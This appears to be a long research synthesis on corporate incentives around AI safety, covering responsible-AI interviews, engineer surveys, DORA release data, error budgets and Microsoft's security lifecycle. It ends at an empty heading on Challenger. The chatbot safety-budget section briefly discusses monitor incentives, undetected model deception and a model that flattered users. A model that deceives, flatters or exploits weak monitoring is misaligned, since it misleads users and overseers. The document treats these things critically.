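Deng and colleagues found four arguments that practitioners use to win support: regulation, reputation and long-term profit, customer demand, and tools that make the work easier. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked what had worked in getting companies to prioritize responsible AI. They interviewed 16 people at 13 companies who either influenced these decisions or could see how leaders made them.

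Regulation was the most effective argument in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, executives can't stop it by disagreeing. Half of the 26 interviewees described taking guidance from legal and policy staff or setting priorities by regulatory risk. Laws can have this effect before they are in force, because companies also write policies and hire staff in anticipation. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation by Malone-Gawu (2025), several of the nine AI practitioners also saw regulation as a safeguard, because without it they had to justify fairness work against deadlines and budgets. The study is very small, but its participants describe the same pressures as those in the larger studies. Some of Ali's interviewees warned about uniform rules, such as a law requiring every platform to collect data on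 its users' race or sex, which might do more harm than good.

All 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed mentioned the fear of bad publicity. Practitioners keep lists of other companies' failures to show their own leaders. Companies can fear even a weak lawsuit, because it might force them to hand over embarrassing internal documents. But fear can also lead a company to hide its responsible AI work. One refused to talk about its work or make it visible, in case journalists found fault with it. Praise had much less effect than criticism, and only one interviewee could name an award that had made a difference.

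Interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that ethics staff had unusual freedom to change products during elections or periods of unrest, and that some of the changes lasted. One engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content at such times grew into a wider project. Relying on crises to make progress is uncomfortable, since something has to go wrong first.

Customers matter most where the product depends on trust. An interviewee at a bank told Wang and colleagues that the bank would lose customers' confidence if its brand were damaged, and one at a small hiring company said the company would not win customers without the trust of underserved communities. In studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once coworkers saw that customers were asking for it.

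Reducing effort is perhaps the easiest of the four to arrange. Some companies have built fairness measures into the system that engineers already use to compare two versions of a product, so the effect on fairness appears beside the effect on revenue and nobody has to be persuaded to run a separate test. One of Ahlawat's interviewees pointed out that getting someone to act on the result was much harder.

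Critics of the business arguments think these arguments turn safety into branding. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or acted ethically only where it suited them commercially. A specialist who wins support by saying that safety is good for business also has no argument left when a safety measure would hurt the business. One product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fix carried no legal risk and clearly hurt the product, there was virtually no way to get it done. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because there was too little of it to affect the team's main targets.

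These arguments have some merit, because a fix protects users just as well when the company makes it for selfish reasons. Many of Ahlawat's interviewees also sincerely believed that an ethical product was a better product. A chatbot that invents facts, for example, is both hazardous and annoying, so its maker would want to fix it even if safety were not a concern. The business case works well for such faults, but it does little for people who are too few to affect the company's figures or who are not customers at all.

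Regulation can reach those people, but it also narrows the work. One of Ahlawat's interviewees had worked on transparency until the team switched to compliance, and felt they were now serving the company and the regulators instead of the people who would use the product. Vague laws also leave companies to decide what compliance means. Deng and colleagues warn that firms may set up committees and fill in forms that satisfy a regulator without changing any product. They would prefer rules that make a company show how it acted on the risks it found. That seems right, because such rules are harder to satisfy with committees and forms alone.

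### Who answered the researchers

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part would not let the researchers record them. Nobody can tell from the interviews whether the people who did not take part had worse stories to tell or little to complain about.

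Most of those who did answer were in the United States. All of Ahlawat's interviewees worked there, as did all the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of their 161 papers that included Americans, about 80% in one place and 38% in another. On either figure, the research leans heavily towards Western companies. Only nine of the papers included anyone from Asia.

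A more serious limitation is that so many participants worked in responsible AI. Most specialists would probably say their employer gives their specialty too little money and attention. Responsible AI staff also see only part of what happens. Ahlawat's interviewees could speak at length about finding and measuring problems, but often admitted they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. The product managers' testimony is therefore valuable, even though there is less of it. Product managers have no obvious reason to exaggerate the troubles of ethics staff, and they too describe pressure to ship and weak rewards for caution.

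The technology industry was also involved in some of the research. Google funded Smith and colleagues' study, and a large technology company helped to recruit the interviewees. Five of the nine people who wrote the 161-paper review work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they may be inclined to see progress in a field they helped to build. But their main finding, that companies still put this work behind almost everything else, is not flattering to Microsoft.

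The evidence is thinnest on the most powerful systems. Most of the papers are about older kinds of AI that score or classify things, such as loan applications, and Deng and colleagues could not say whether the findings apply to generative AI. They call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace is faster and the stakes are higher, but acknowledge that researchers have trouble getting access to the people who do the work.

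## Do engineers raise risks, and does it work? Surveys and experiments

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer who raised two risks at work, with opposite results. One was an error in safety simulations for construction cranes. Several crane accidents had been in the news and everybody was nervous, so the company investigated thoroughly and found a data entry mistake. The other was in insurance software. A client wanted to round down property coordinates when checking whether properties qualified for cover, which would have wrongly denied it to some owners. The engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood, suggested that the software mark borderline properties for a further check. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he quit.

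To prevent harm this way, an engineer has to notice the risk, decide it is their responsibility and tell someone, and then somebody has to change the product. The insurance complaint failed only at the last step, but many risks never get that far. The interviews in the previous section were mostly with specialists whose job is to look for harm. Engineers with other work to finish write most of the code, and surveys and experiments give a better idea of how they behave.

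In the summer of 2022, Widder and colleagues used Twitter, programming forums and the blog of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to find engineers who had had ethical concerns about their work. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common worry was military use (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Objections ranged from a single bug to an employer's whole business, such as payday lending. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a call, and the researchers acknowledge that their results can't show how common any concern is among engineers generally. The study is useful mainly for its detail about what happened after engineers had these concerns.

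### Noticing the risk

Some of the best evidence on whether developers notice risks comes from experiments on password storage. A website should store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is very hard to turn back into the original, so that a thief who copies the database gains little. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) describes two laboratory studies in which 40 computer science students built the registration page for a university social network. None of the 20 students whose instructions didn't mention security stored the passwords securely, although two tried and gave up. Of the 20 whose instructions asked for security, 12 achieved at least some. Fifteen of the 28 who failed said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer.

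The researchers then posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers online for €100 or €200 each. They revealed that the job was part of a study only after the work was finished. The freelancers did about as well as the students. Asking for security made a statistically significant difference. Doubling the pay had no detectable effect, but a modest effect could easily have gone undetected with so few people. The researchers mistakenly gave the first 17 freelancers code that already loaded two security libraries. Even with that hint, none of those 17 produced a secure solution unless explicitly asked to.

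Asking developers for security did not ensure that they knew how to provide it. Some freelancers used Base64, an encoding that makes text look scrambled but that anyone can reverse. Better tools helped. Half the students worked with Spring, a software framework with secure password storage built in, and of those who achieved any security, all but one scored six points out of seven. Students who had to write the protection themselves scored anywhere from two to six. But students used Spring's protection only if they were instructed to store passwords securely.

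These experiments support writing safety requirements before building starts. They also show the limits of that advice, because a manager who writes "store password securely" has already noticed the risk. Password theft is an old problem with a known solution, but a team building an AI agent may face a danger that nobody on the team has thought of, so nobody would write a requirement for it.

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 and surveyed 86 developers who build products on models that others have trained. Between 78% and 97% of the survey respondents rated each of eight safety concerns as very or extremely important. These ratings are limited evidence of awareness, since few people who are shown a list of dangers will call them unimportant. The relative scores are more informative. Irresponsible or unintended use, such as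 a company letting software decide whom to lay off without human oversight, received the lowest average score, yet it figured in 31% of the 874 cases they examined in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. The developers therefore seem to have underrated misuse, although the database relies on submissions from the public and so misses many faults that users can't see.

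The interviewees' habits also suggest that developers often notice risks late. Fourteen of the 18 described testing the model for safety, but only five mentioned looking up information about it beforehand and only three mentioned examining what was in the data. By the time they tested the model, they had already chosen it. Interviews with 40 developers in *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) suggest a related problem: developers often do not realise how many ethical decisions they make. A developer who sees the choice of model as purely technical has no reason to ask about harm.

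Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google built a tool called Farsight (2024) to prompt that question earlier. While someone writes instructions for an AI application, Farsight shows news reports of related AI failures and suggests who might be harmed. In a test with 42 people who prototype such applications, those who had used it were better afterwards at identifying possible harms on their own. This is encouraging, but the researchers measured the harms people could name, so we don't know whether any of them would have built a different product.

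### Deciding whose job it is

Engineers often think they should consider ethics but that someone else is responsible for the outcome. Computer Weekly's *What would coders do in ethical grey areas?* reports that 79% of programmers in Stack Overflow's 2018 survey felt obliged to consider the ethical implications of their code. Just under 20% held the person who wrote unethical code responsible for it, while 57.5% blamed senior management and 22% blamed whoever had the idea. Blaming management is reasonable when management gives the orders, but an engineer who does so may also expect management to have checked for ethical problems.

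Eight of the 18 interviewees in Gao's study likewise relied on the company that supplied a model or tool to have followed good safety practice. One mentioned disclaimers in the documentation as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures. Several of Naiakshina's freelancers did not feel responsible for security when the client hadn't mentioned it. Product managers, as the previous section described, sometimes assumed that another team had dealt with safety. If enough people make that assumption, a product can reach the public without anyone having examined a risk that several of them could have found.

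Professional codes of ethics are meant to prevent this by telling engineers that such matters are their responsibility. The best-known code in computing belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested it on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer and chose what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to take code home on a personal drive or stay late at work. About half saw the code of ethics first. Seeing it made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals.

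The comparison group read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested only whether the code added anything to that reminder. With about 50 professionals in each group, a small effect would also have been hard to detect. The result therefore doesn't prove that codes are useless. But many employees encounter such a code by reading it once when they start a job, and the experiment offers little evidence that this changes what they do.

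One of the 11 situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced cars' pollution only when it detected an official test. By the paper's counts, 42 of the 105 professionals and 12 of the 63 students were willing to write software of this kind. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting decisions to real disasters may work better than a list of principles, an idea Farsight also relies on. They may be right, but the study didn't randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

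Hurry can also affect whether people stop for a problem. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists Darley and Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk, and on the way each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Among students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those told they were already late. Some were going to talk about the Good Samaritan, the parable of a traveller who stops to help a stranger, but the topic made no significant difference to whether they helped.

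The experiment was small. Only about ten students were in the greatest hurry, so 10% of that group is one person. Greenwald reanalysed the data in 1975 and argued that there were too few students to conclude that the parable had no effect, and that the data, if anything, suggested that it had one. Darley and Batson thought hurry had an effect because many of the late students were torn between the man in the doorway and the experimenter who was waiting for them. An engineer with colleagues waiting for a feature is in a similar position, and may put off dealing with a worrying test result out of loyalty to the team.

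There is even less evidence from software. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 people who work in software. Only 22 said that deadlines received the most consideration when their team developed new features, and 14 of those said this got in the way of ethics. Another 103 said that quality, which the question defined as including safety and accessibility, came first. Critics of move-fast culture might have expected a worse result, but some respondents may have chosen quality because they would like it to be true of their team.

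### Saying so

Most people who notice a problem seem to tell someone. In Olson's survey, 123 of the 217 respondents said their employer's software had ethical issues, a broad term that included poor accessibility as well as privacy violations. Only 19% of this group said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues. A quarter said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed an issue.

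Olson and colleagues recruited respondents through a website that pays people to take part in research, and sought out groups that earlier studies had neglected. White men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones each made up about 28% of respondents. The women were more likely to say that they spoke up and that colleagues valued their opinions. The researchers suggest that South African business culture's emphasis on consensus may explain this. That's possible, but sex, race and country overlapped too heavily in the sample to separate their effects, and people in different countries may answer such questions differently.

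*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports less hopeful results. Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024, and more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. They also asked what developers would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for instance by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. In response, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter higher. The question was hypothetical and the sample was not random. The two surveys can also both be right, because an engineer can object to a feature and still build it.

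Widder's interviewees explained why people give in. One said that people give ethics less weight when their position is insecure, for example because they have dependants or a medical condition. This interviewee also said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, who need a job to stay in the United States, have very little time to find another if they lose theirs, so they take whatever is available. Another interviewee objected to a project in the aid sector, and a director told him that the sector was small and his career in it was more or less over. Those who did take a stand often had something to fall back on. One had received life insurance money after his father's death, and another's parents had promised that he wouldn't end up homeless. Experienced engineers also found it easier to ask for a different project.

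Managers usually hope to encourage candour by changing how the team behaves. The standard idea is psychological safety, which the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson defined as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks. Members of such a team expect that they can admit a mistake, ask a naive question or contradict the boss without punishment or humiliation. Because psychological safety is a belief about the team rather than a personality trait, the same engineer may speak freely in one team and keep quiet in the next. It is also different from job security, so an engineer with a supportive team leader may still fear losing a job or a visa.

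A friendly atmosphere does not always make it easier to object. Some of Widder's respondents found it harder because their boss was nice or had made efforts to bond with them. One interviewee said working remotely made it easier because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion. Others found that trust and easy access to executives helped. The difference may lie in the purpose of the friendliness. If a friendly boss is visibly hurt by criticism, staff have another reason to withhold it.

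Medical researchers have tested more directly than software researchers whether people can learn to speak up, because hospitals can stage an emergency and watch what staff do. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up before or after a simulated operation. The simulation gave them reasons to challenge other members of the surgical team. Those who had already attended the workshop challenged their colleagues no more than those who had not. Training for junior doctors has sometimes gone better, so this trial doesn't settle the question, but it is a reason not to judge a course by how confident people feel at the end of it.

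### Getting a change

Of the people in Olson's survey who answered a question about their influence, 27% said their views rarely or never influenced the final product, so a clear majority thought they had some influence. Those who spoke up more often also reported more influence, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.585. Perhaps speaking up more often increases influence, or perhaps people keep speaking up only where somebody listens. Olson and colleagues worry about the second possibility, because engineers whose concerns are ignored may stop raising them, and managers may take the silence to mean that all is well.

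Widder's cases are much gloomier, and the two studies probably measured different things. Someone who persuades a colleague to improve the colour contrast on a page has influenced the final product, but many of Widder's engineers wanted to cancel a feature or close down a product. The researchers found that concerns were harder to resolve the more they called the organisation's goals into question. The crane error was easy in this respect because nobody wanted the simulations to be wrong. An engineer at a payday lender said that raising his concern would amount to asking the founders to shut down the business.

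Even small changes could be rejected because of the work involved. One manager wanted an app to show where employees were at all times. The engineer pointed out that most people had the app on their personal phones, and proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. The manager agreed that the company could not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the fix because it was too much work. Another engineer suggested making a virtual reality product usable with one hand, as a well-known competitor had, and was told that nobody had asked for it. Both engineers had identified a problem and proposed a solution, and lacked only the authority to commit the company's time to it.

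Some engineers did succeed, either by persuasion or by refusing to do the work. A researcher who worried that a face recognition project would lead to surveillance argued that the team had too few people for it. The team switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person, which was also less open to abuse. An engineer working on hospital software refused to take part in a rushed update that he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A company can hardly base its safety on employees who can find another reason to object or are willing to lose their jobs.

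Refusing work or quitting had mixed results. One person who turned down a contract learned that the company had hired someone else, and wished he had taken the job and done it badly. In another case, the client cancelled the project after a contractor resigned. Interviewees thought a threat to quit was more effective when a large group made it, but only two mentioned unions. One of the two had tried to organise his colleagues, and none joined him. The experience was hard on individuals. The engineer from the insurance case was once so distressed by what he had to build that he vomited in the car park before work.

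Edmondson's research links willingness to speak up with team performance. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to seek feedback and discuss their errors, and teams that did so received better performance ratings from people outside the team. This pattern was consistent with psychological safety encouraging learning, which in turn improves performance. But the study covered only one company and did not experimentally vary psychological safety, so good performance may also have made it easier for teams to talk about mistakes. The ratings also measured the general quality of the teams' work, not accidents or harm to people outside the company.

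An earlier study by Edmondson compared hospital units and found more recorded medication errors in the better-led ones, probably because their staff were more willing to report errors, not because they made more of them. An AI company that counts the concerns its engineers raise would have the same problem, since a rising number could mean worse products or staff who are more willing to speak up. It would learn more by tracking who decided on each concern, how long the decision took and whether the product changed.

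### How far this is from a launch

The password experiments had one programmer, one fault and a correct answer that the researchers knew in advance. Before a real launch, dozens of people may each hold a piece of the evidence and may reasonably disagree about whether a test result is serious. The freelancers also risked little by doing the job properly. No experiment described here tested people whose actions could make their own colleagues miss a release date, which is where the theory of deadlines and rewards predicts the most trouble.

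Surveys reach people who have been in that position, but rely on their own accounts. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 38% of respondents at small start-ups thought their product was having a net negative effect on society, compared with 11% at large firms. Start-ups may do more harm, or their staff may be more open about it. Surveys also can't show whether an engineer who lost an argument was right. Some concerns are mistaken, and a manager who overrules a mistaken concern has done nothing wrong.

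The companies that train the most powerful models are almost absent from this research. Only one of Widder's 21 interviewees worked for a big technology company at the time, and he did not talk about concerns there. In 2024, TIME reported on a study for the US State Department by the company Gladstone AI, whose researchers had spoken to more than 200 people, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Some safety staff at these companies apparently worried that commercial incentives were distorting their executives' decisions. This is weak evidence, because the 200 also included government officials and outside experts, the employees were anonymous, and there was no count of how many shared the worry or had tried to do anything about it.

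AI companies could run a better test. Security teams already send colleagues fake phishing emails to see who reports them. Similarly, a company could plant a harmless but realistic fault in some of its products a few weeks before release, tell only a few senior people, and record who noticed it, who reported it and whether anyone moved the release date. If it assigned tight and relaxed schedules at random, it could measure how deadlines affect each step.

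## Does releasing faster make software less safe? Records from software companies

Software companies can count their releases and how many went wrong, but most people in the interviews and surveys could not count ethical problems in this way. The best-known research on these release counts comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme that grew out of a 2013 study and joined Google Cloud in 2018. Its results still depend on what people report about their own teams. Nearly 5,000 technology workers answered the survey for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025).

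DORA uses five measures. Three describe throughput: how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. The other two describe instability: the share of releases that need immediate repair, and the share that are unplanned and follow an incident.

DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. If it were real, the fastest teams would have the most failures. DORA sorted teams into seven groups, and the two best, with 40% of respondents between them, did well on both speed and stability. Another 15% worked on teams that released slowly but had stable systems and good products. A further 7% were on teams that released rarely and had very unstable systems. DORA presents this last group as a warning about speed without stability, but these teams are slow, so they are better evidence that releasing rarely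 does not guarantee stability.

### Why the correlation doesn't settle it

Suppose ten teams with thorough automated tests release every working day, and 5% of their releases fail. Ten other teams with poor tests release once a month, and 20% of their releases fail. A survey of all 20 would find that teams that release more often have a lower failure rate, but the tests explain the difference. If the second group began releasing every working day without improving its tests, and 20% of its releases still failed, each team would go from one failure every five months to about four a month.

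Even the well-tested teams in this example have about one failure a month, five times as many as the slow teams. The well-tested teams look more stable because DORA measures failures as a share of releases. Their failures may well be smaller and shorter, since each release changes less, but the failure rate doesn't measure size or duration.

Reliable releases may also lead teams to release faster, because a team whose releases rarely fail has less reason to delay them. DORA tries to compare people in similar circumstances, but it can adjust only for what it measured, and it calls its survey "a snapshot, not a video". People can also misjudge their own work. DORA cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% while the developers believed they were 20% more efficient.

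The bigger problem for AI safety is that DORA counts a release as failed only when someone has to step in. If a company releases a lending model that turns down qualified women and nobody notices, the release counts as a success. DORA's results are reassuring about crashes and outages, but they capture little of the harm caused by software that keeps running normally.

### More code than people can read

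In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. By 2025, people who used AI more reported higher throughput, but still more instability. DORA looked for signs that AI use reduced the effects of instability and found none, as instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. This is evidence against the argument, made by some defenders of speed, that extra failures are acceptable because AI also makes repairs quicker.

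Heavier users of AI also reported better code, so the problem may arise after the code is written. Google Cloud (2025) argues that more changes cause instability when a company lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback. Teams may also have less time to check the code. One interviewee told DORA that managers now expected more work sooner because of AI, and that the company's leaders had set a hard deadline. If that is common, companies are using the time AI saves to shorten schedules instead of testing for longer.

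DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) treats the extra instability as a temporary effect of learning. That may be right, but the report relies on the 2025 survey, which cannot show that the instability will pass. In the report's financial example, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. If each failure lasts four hours and an hour of downtime costs $100,000, the annual cost of failures rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million. Elsewhere in the report, six extra features bring in almost $1 million of revenue. A company with both sets of figures would gain from releasing faster, before paying for the AI tools, even though its downtime had risen by a third. The figures are invented, but the method counts users' losses only where they cost the company money.

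AI companies have gone furthest in having AI write their code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says Claude now writes most of the company's code. If AI let every engineer at a company contribute ten times as much code per day, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need ten hours to read it all with the same care. Engineers would have to read faster, read only some of the code, or leave much of the checking to machines.

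DX (2026), which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports that AI generated nearly 30% of merged code (code accepted into a team's shared product) in the first quarter of 2026. It also found that some teams had 50% more defects. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that the busiest 5% of teams on its testing service nearly doubled their activity in a year, while the median team's activity rose only 4%.

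Several sources suggest that checking has become the bottleneck. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes developers who merged 98% more changes with AI while their companies delivered no faster overall. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers managing and correcting AI output. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year.

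Automated checks seem to be adapting faster than people. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) drew on 22 million automated build-and-test runs on CircleCI in August 2026. The pass rate for tests on teams' main versions had risen after falling to a five-year low, and teams were repairing failures sooner. But the number of separate pieces of work in progress on a typical day had grown by 40% since the first quarter, and most teams were not delivering faster. DX, Faros AI and CircleCI all sell products for managing this problem, and none of these figures measures how carefully anyone read the code.

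InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases after AI more than doubled the number of changes the company merged each month. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, wants companies to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review (*AI is an Amplifier*, 2026), though he acknowledged to TechTarget that, with constant pressure to move faster, "stability kind of comes second". Relying less on human reviewers is reasonable if machines can detect the faults that matter.

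### Error budgets

Google's *Embracing Risk* explains how the company's reliability engineers use error budgets. Product managers set a target, for example that a service must work 99.9% of the time over 30 days. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%, or 43.2 minutes of failure. A monitoring system records the failures, and the team may release only while some of the budget is left.

Suppose one bad release takes the service down for 30 minutes on day 3, and another for 20 minutes on day 12. The team has exceeded its downtime limit by 6.8 minutes, so releases stop. If nothing else fails, the first outage drops out of the 30-day window on day 33 and the team can release again. Google Cloud (2018) prefers a rolling window to calendar months. With calendar months, a team that exceeded its limit on day 1 could not release for the rest of the month, while one that exceeded it on day 28 might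 not have to delay anything.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) exempts security fixes and the most urgent repairs from the freeze. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and commit to at least one top-priority repair. Stopping changes is effective because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

Without such a rule, Google's product developers and reliability engineers would argue before every risky release about how much testing is enough, because Google judges the developers largely on speed and the engineers on stability. Google admits that the outcome may depend on who negotiates better. With an error budget, they have the argument once, when they set the target. An engineer who later wants to stop a release can point to a number that the product manager has already agreed to. The ethics workers in the interviews had no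 such number and had to persuade people in one meeting after another.

The budget also gives developers a reason to be careful. When it is nearly used up, they will want more testing themselves, since another outage would delay their launch. But Google points out that this works only if the reliability engineers can stop a launch. A team that is struggling to launch may also loosen the target, so whoever sets the target ultimately controls whether launches go ahead.

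In a staged rollout, as at Facebook, a new version goes first to a small share of users, so faults use up the budget more slowly. A fault that stops the service for everyone for an hour uses 60 minutes, more than the entire budget. If the same fault reaches only 1% of users and engineers roll back to the old version after an hour, it uses the equivalent of 0.6 minutes. A team with good rollback can therefore release often and still meet a strict target.

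### Microsoft's attempt to design for security

Google could already measure downtime when it introduced error budgets. Security was harder for Microsoft to measure in 2002, because a flaw can go unnoticed in a product for years. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) observed that progress towards trustworthy software is harder to measure than performance or a list of features. In 2001, Microsoft had issued a record 60 security bulletins, its public notices of flaws and repairs.

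On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when Microsoft had to choose between adding features and fixing security, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the memo with a sceptical introduction, complaining that Microsoft had stopped its Outlook email program from spreading viruses only after years of public humiliation.

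Microsoft halted work on its next server system and on updates to two existing versions of Windows for 10 to 12 weeks while developers searched the code for flaws, according to *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002). More than 8,000 developers, program managers and testers took part in the Windows review, which Steven Lipner helped to lead (Lipner, *Practical Assurance*). But the server system, later named Windows Server 2003, was already in public testing, and some customers had begun to install it. Microsoft quotes Lipner as saying that they were "jumping into this in the middle of the project". At this point, security work still largely meant inspecting software that Microsoft had already built.

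The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) moved security work earlier in development. Senior leaders approved it around 2004, as Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. The process began with training, and during design, teams had to write threat models, which set out how someone might attack the product. While writing code, they ran tools that scan it for known kinds of mistake, and they then held a "security push" of code review and testing. According to Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, a team independent of the developers had to carry out a Final Security Review before the product could be released. This gave people outside the development team a chance to delay a launch, although requiring a review is weaker than requiring the product to pass it.

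Naraine (2005) reported in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* that the SDL was mandatory for all internet-facing products by March 2005. The first products developed under the SDL from start to finish, including the database SQL Server 2005, came out later that year, more than three years after the memo.

The best-known result comes from Windows Server 2003. Microsoft issued nine "critical" or "important" security bulletins for it in its first 320 days on the market, 78% fewer than the 40 issued for Windows 2000 Server in its own first 320 days. Windows Server 2003 went on sale before the complete Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) existed, so the drop mainly reflects the 2002 review and the design changes that went with it.

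Other things could explain part of the fall. Windows Server 2003 built on Windows 2000, so it would have benefited from three years of repairs to the older system. It also had few users at first, so attackers and researchers may have concentrated on older systems. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the new generation of server systems would take several years to make up even half of those in use. Microsoft also decided what deserved a bulletin and how to rate it. But more people were probably looking for flaws in 2003 than in 2000, which would make the fall more impressive.

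Microsoft also reduced what an attacker could reach in a standard installation. In *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003*, Howard (2003) warned outside developers that the changes might affect their own software. So the code may have contained almost as many flaws as before, with fewer exposed. This hardly counts against Microsoft, because a design requirement should make a product harder to attack, even if that causes some inconvenience.

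The episode is good evidence that a large software company can build a neglected quality into its products, but weaker evidence of how many flaws this prevented. It is less useful as evidence about companies that release every day. Microsoft had about three years between these two server systems, so it could absorb a halt of 10 to 12 weeks more easily than a company whose rival may launch next month. The order also came from the company's leadership after public embarrassment, which fits what some interviewees said about ethics work advancing after a crisis.

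### A safety budget for a chatbot

Google's engineers do not treat all failures alike. In an app that stores people's contacts, they would fix missing profile pictures promptly but leave the service running. If the app showed one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it would be right to shut down the whole service during the repair. An AI company that wanted an error budget for safety would have to decide which faults are minor enough to fix while the product keeps running.

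Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in 30 days, and the company decides that no more than one in 100,000 may contain dangerous medical advice, a limit of 100 conversations. There are actually 200, but nobody knows. An outage sets off an alarm, but a person who receives bad advice may never find out it was bad. So the company uses an automatic detector to flag suspicious conversations, which staff then check.

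If the detector catches 40% of the 200 dangerous conversations, staff find 80. The budget of 100 appears to have 20 left, so releases continue, although the actual total is already twice the limit. If the company improves the detector so that it catches 90%, staff find 180 and releases stop, even though the chatbot is no worse. A team that wants to keep releasing therefore has a reason to prefer the weaker detector.

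Checking also takes a lot of work. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless conversation in every 1,000, staff must read about 10,000 harmless ones to find those 80. If they instead read a random sample of 20,000 conversations, they would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no dangerous advice. Deception is even harder to detect, because a reader may not recognise a plausible lie. Users' ratings may also mislead the company, since people can enjoy a model that flatters them, as ChatGPT did after an update in 2025.

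Freezing releases is also a poor remedy for an unsafe model. After an outage, engineers restore the service, and the freeze prevents new faults. But if the current model is giving dangerous advice, a freeze leaves it in use. A safety budget would have to trigger a rollback or a shutdown, and a rollback helps only if an earlier version was safer.

An error budget also permits failure up to the limit. Google wants its services to beat their reliability targets, but only slightly, because extra reliability costs money and slows development. That is sensible for downtime, but it is much harder to defend telling a team that it can take more risks because it has 20 dangerous conversations left in this month's budget. For the worst harms, such as working instructions for a weapon, the only acceptable budget is zero, so the company has to rely on tests before release.

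A budget could still work for faults that are common and easy to recognise, such as refusing harmless questions. For hidden faults, the SDL is the better model, because designers use a threat model to think about an attack before anyone has suffered one. But Microsoft had tools to scan code for known mistakes, and AI companies have nothing as dependable for finding deception in a model. Microsoft could also send its customers a fix, whereas published model weights cannot be recalled, so their safeguards have to be in place before release.

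## What accident inquiries in other industries found

Nobody can undo a rocket launch or a reactor accident, so the space and nuclear industries have long had to rely on advance warnings. Official inquiries into their accidents are useful evidence because investigators can compel testimony and read internal messages. This lets them trace a warning from the engineer who gave it to the manager who ignored it, which surveys can't do. But investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, and nobody holds an inquiry when managers overrule a warning that turns out to be mistaken.

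### The night before Challenger's launch

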